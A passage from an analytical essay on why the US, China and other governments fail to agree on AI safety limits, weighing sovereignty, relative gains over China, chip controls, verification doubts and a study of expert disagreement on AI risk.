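America's new rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day the leaders met. In the interview where he announced the military understanding, Bessent defended the rule and called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In his view, keeping China behind is itself a safety policy. According to Lim and Kok, Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it catching up. Both governments can therefore say that AI is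 dangerous, even though Washington worries most about Chinese AI and Beijing objects to being kept behind.

The next test is the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14–15 December. The US planned to ask members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026). The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026) reports that the US, as host, has also not invited South Africa. The heads of the UN, the IMF and the World Bank are not invited either, according to Fitzgerald and Massoud's *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (2026). Whatever the reasons for these exclusions, fewer people will be there to ask for a share of AI's benefits. Britain holds the presidency next and wants a single set of global principles and standards for AI.

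### Why Washington refused

The United States held out more often than any other major power in these episodes, so its choices are the best test of the rival explanations.

| If this were the main reason | Washington would be expected to | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief in the risk | Ignore safety arrangements of every kind | Rejected limits, but proposed the incident channel itself |
| A dispute over burdens | Accept whatever costs it nothing | Accepted the Delhi declaration, but voted against a panel that cost it little |
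| Relative gains | Protect its lead over China above all | Kept chip controls out of the talks and tightened them |
| Sovereignty | Refuse UN bodies, even harmless ones | Opposed the panel and the Dialogue, but dealt directly with Beijing |
| Doubt about verification | Ask for inspections or complain that cheating would be easy | Discussed mistrust, but negotiated nothing that needed inspecting |

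Concerns about sovereignty explain most of the refusals at the UN, and concerns about relative gains explain the treatment of chips. Neither fully explains why Washington has not put firm limits on its own developers, which it could do without a foreign institution. It may doubt the risks, fear losing its lead, or be reluctant to give up income.

Verification is the hardest obstacle to judge. Fearon's work on arms control implies that governments may never argue about the terms of a limit they think is unenforceable. The lack of public disputes over AI inspections is therefore weak evidence that inspections would be easy to agree on.

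Distribution alone cannot explain the American position. The President does not accept the UN panel's description of the danger, and his government has opposed institutions that would cost it almost nothing. Its rivalry with China would also continue even if every poor country received all the computing time it wanted. That rivalry is partly a dispute over shares of power, and money can't easily make up for a smaller share.

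### Do governments share an estimate of the danger?

Dunya News reported in September that Trump had dismissed concerns about AI's risks as a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". But in Shenzhen he said AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, and his Treasury secretary talks about shared risks. The administration seems to accept dangers such as cyberattacks and military accidents, while Trump rejects the more alarming forecasts that might justify a slowdown.

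Official views in China may be moving the other way. In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger language on the danger. Qiushi is written largely for party officials, so the essay is probably better evidence of what they take seriously than a summit speech would be. But it is only one essay, and it is not a government estimate that negotiators could use.

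Even the experts whom governments might consult disagree. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement in interviews from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American programme with many guests from technology and science. They used AI models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort them into five types: current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and values. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for premises where the two could not both be right. They called a disagreement a "root" disagreement if it would remain after the others were settled.

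In disputes over whether AI threatens human survival, 40% of root disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and only 11% about values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

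This seems to support the view that scientific uncertainty is the main obstacle, because disagreements over forecasts and causes are about facts. Koçak and colleagues argued that evidence and research could narrow such disagreements, whereas conflicts over values would need negotiation.

But the study covers podcast guests, such as LeCun and Yampolskiy, who were not negotiating over what anyone would give up or pay for. The method also has no category for self-interest. If a guest forecast a safe future because they owned shares in an AI company, the models would record a disagreement over forecasts. Koçak and colleagues say that they analysed stated reasoning and made no claims about why people gave it.

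Koçak and colleagues did check two other weak points. Two people reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. Because speakers often leave their values unstated, the models also tried to infer missing premises, and they classed 43% of all value premises as implicit. Koçak and colleagues also pointed to an earlier project in which opposing experts spent months in discussion. That project also traced the disagreement mainly to forecasts and causes, and the experts barely moved closer together. This is a reason to doubt that a panel's report would quickly bring governments into agreement.

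Disputes over how to divide the gains from AI can involve factual questions, as the debate about jobs shows. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagreed about whether the gains would spread or stay concentrated, and about what society owes to the people who lose out. Research could help to settle the first disagreement, but not the second.

### Conditions from countries that accept the danger

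The United States and China do not share an assessment of AI's risks, so their behaviour can't show what they would do if they did. Countries that take the warnings more seriously offer a better, though still imperfect, test.

Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned against gatekeeping. France brought the danger before the Security Council, but the day before, President Emmanuel Macron had told the General Assembly that every region should build its own computing power and language models. He acknowledged that a race to develop frontier AI was under way and said France intended to take part. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained of "a race with no ethical boundaries" and objected that a handful of companies were bypassing the UN. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, warned that AI could deepen inequality and offered to host a global AI hub.

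These governments already accept that AI carries serious risks, but they also want to keep or improve their position. More evidence of danger would not make France content to depend on American models. It might even strengthen France's case for building its own, if its government thought it could do so more safely.

China fits this pattern too. It professes concern about losing control of AI and also resists limits that would keep it behind. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that Beijing sees Washington's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem. More research on loss of control would not remove that complaint.

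The incident channel required neither country to give up compute or income, and the Delhi declaration left contributions voluntary. A dispute over burdens could explain why these agreements demand so little, but so could disbelief, concerns about sovereignty or doubts about verification. The exclusion of chips from the September talks is stronger evidence of a distributional dispute, because Beijing had a specific demand and Washington would not discuss it. The two sides then reached an agreement without settling that demand, which suggests that distributional disputes can limit what an agreement contains without preventing one altogether.

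### Can disbelief follow from interest?

A government that would lose from limits on AI might feign doubt about the risks to get better terms. It might also come to doubt them sincerely because doubt is convenient, as people often do when their income depends on a belief. In both cases, better science would have less effect than its advocates expect, because the doubt did not come from a lack of evidence.

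If new evidence made Trump's hoax claim untenable, he could still refuse limits in order to preserve the American lead.

The national interest can't fully explain his disbelief. Under Biden, the United States also led the world in AI and restricted chip sales to China, but it signed the Bletchley declaration and set up an institute to study AI safety. Both presidents wanted to stay ahead, yet they treated the warnings very differently. The industries and voters each president relied on may also have influenced his views.

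Some of the people with the most to lose from limits on AI also warn about its dangers. Altman and Amodei, for example, run companies that could earn enormous sums from more capable models. Their warnings may still be self-interested, since leading companies might profit from rules that keep smaller rivals out. That motive is plausible for expensive licensing, but less so for a cap, which would stop the leaders first.

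Amodei's plan of September 2026, which paired a slowdown with chip controls on China, comes close to a test of both governments' motives. It would have protected much of the American lead, so it should have had some appeal to Washington if falling behind were its only worry. Trump dismissed the scenarios behind the plan, which suggests that disbelief, or unwillingness to give up growth, is a separate obstacle. Beijing's objections are easier to reconcile with concern about the danger, since it could accept much of Amodei's warning and still reject his terms.
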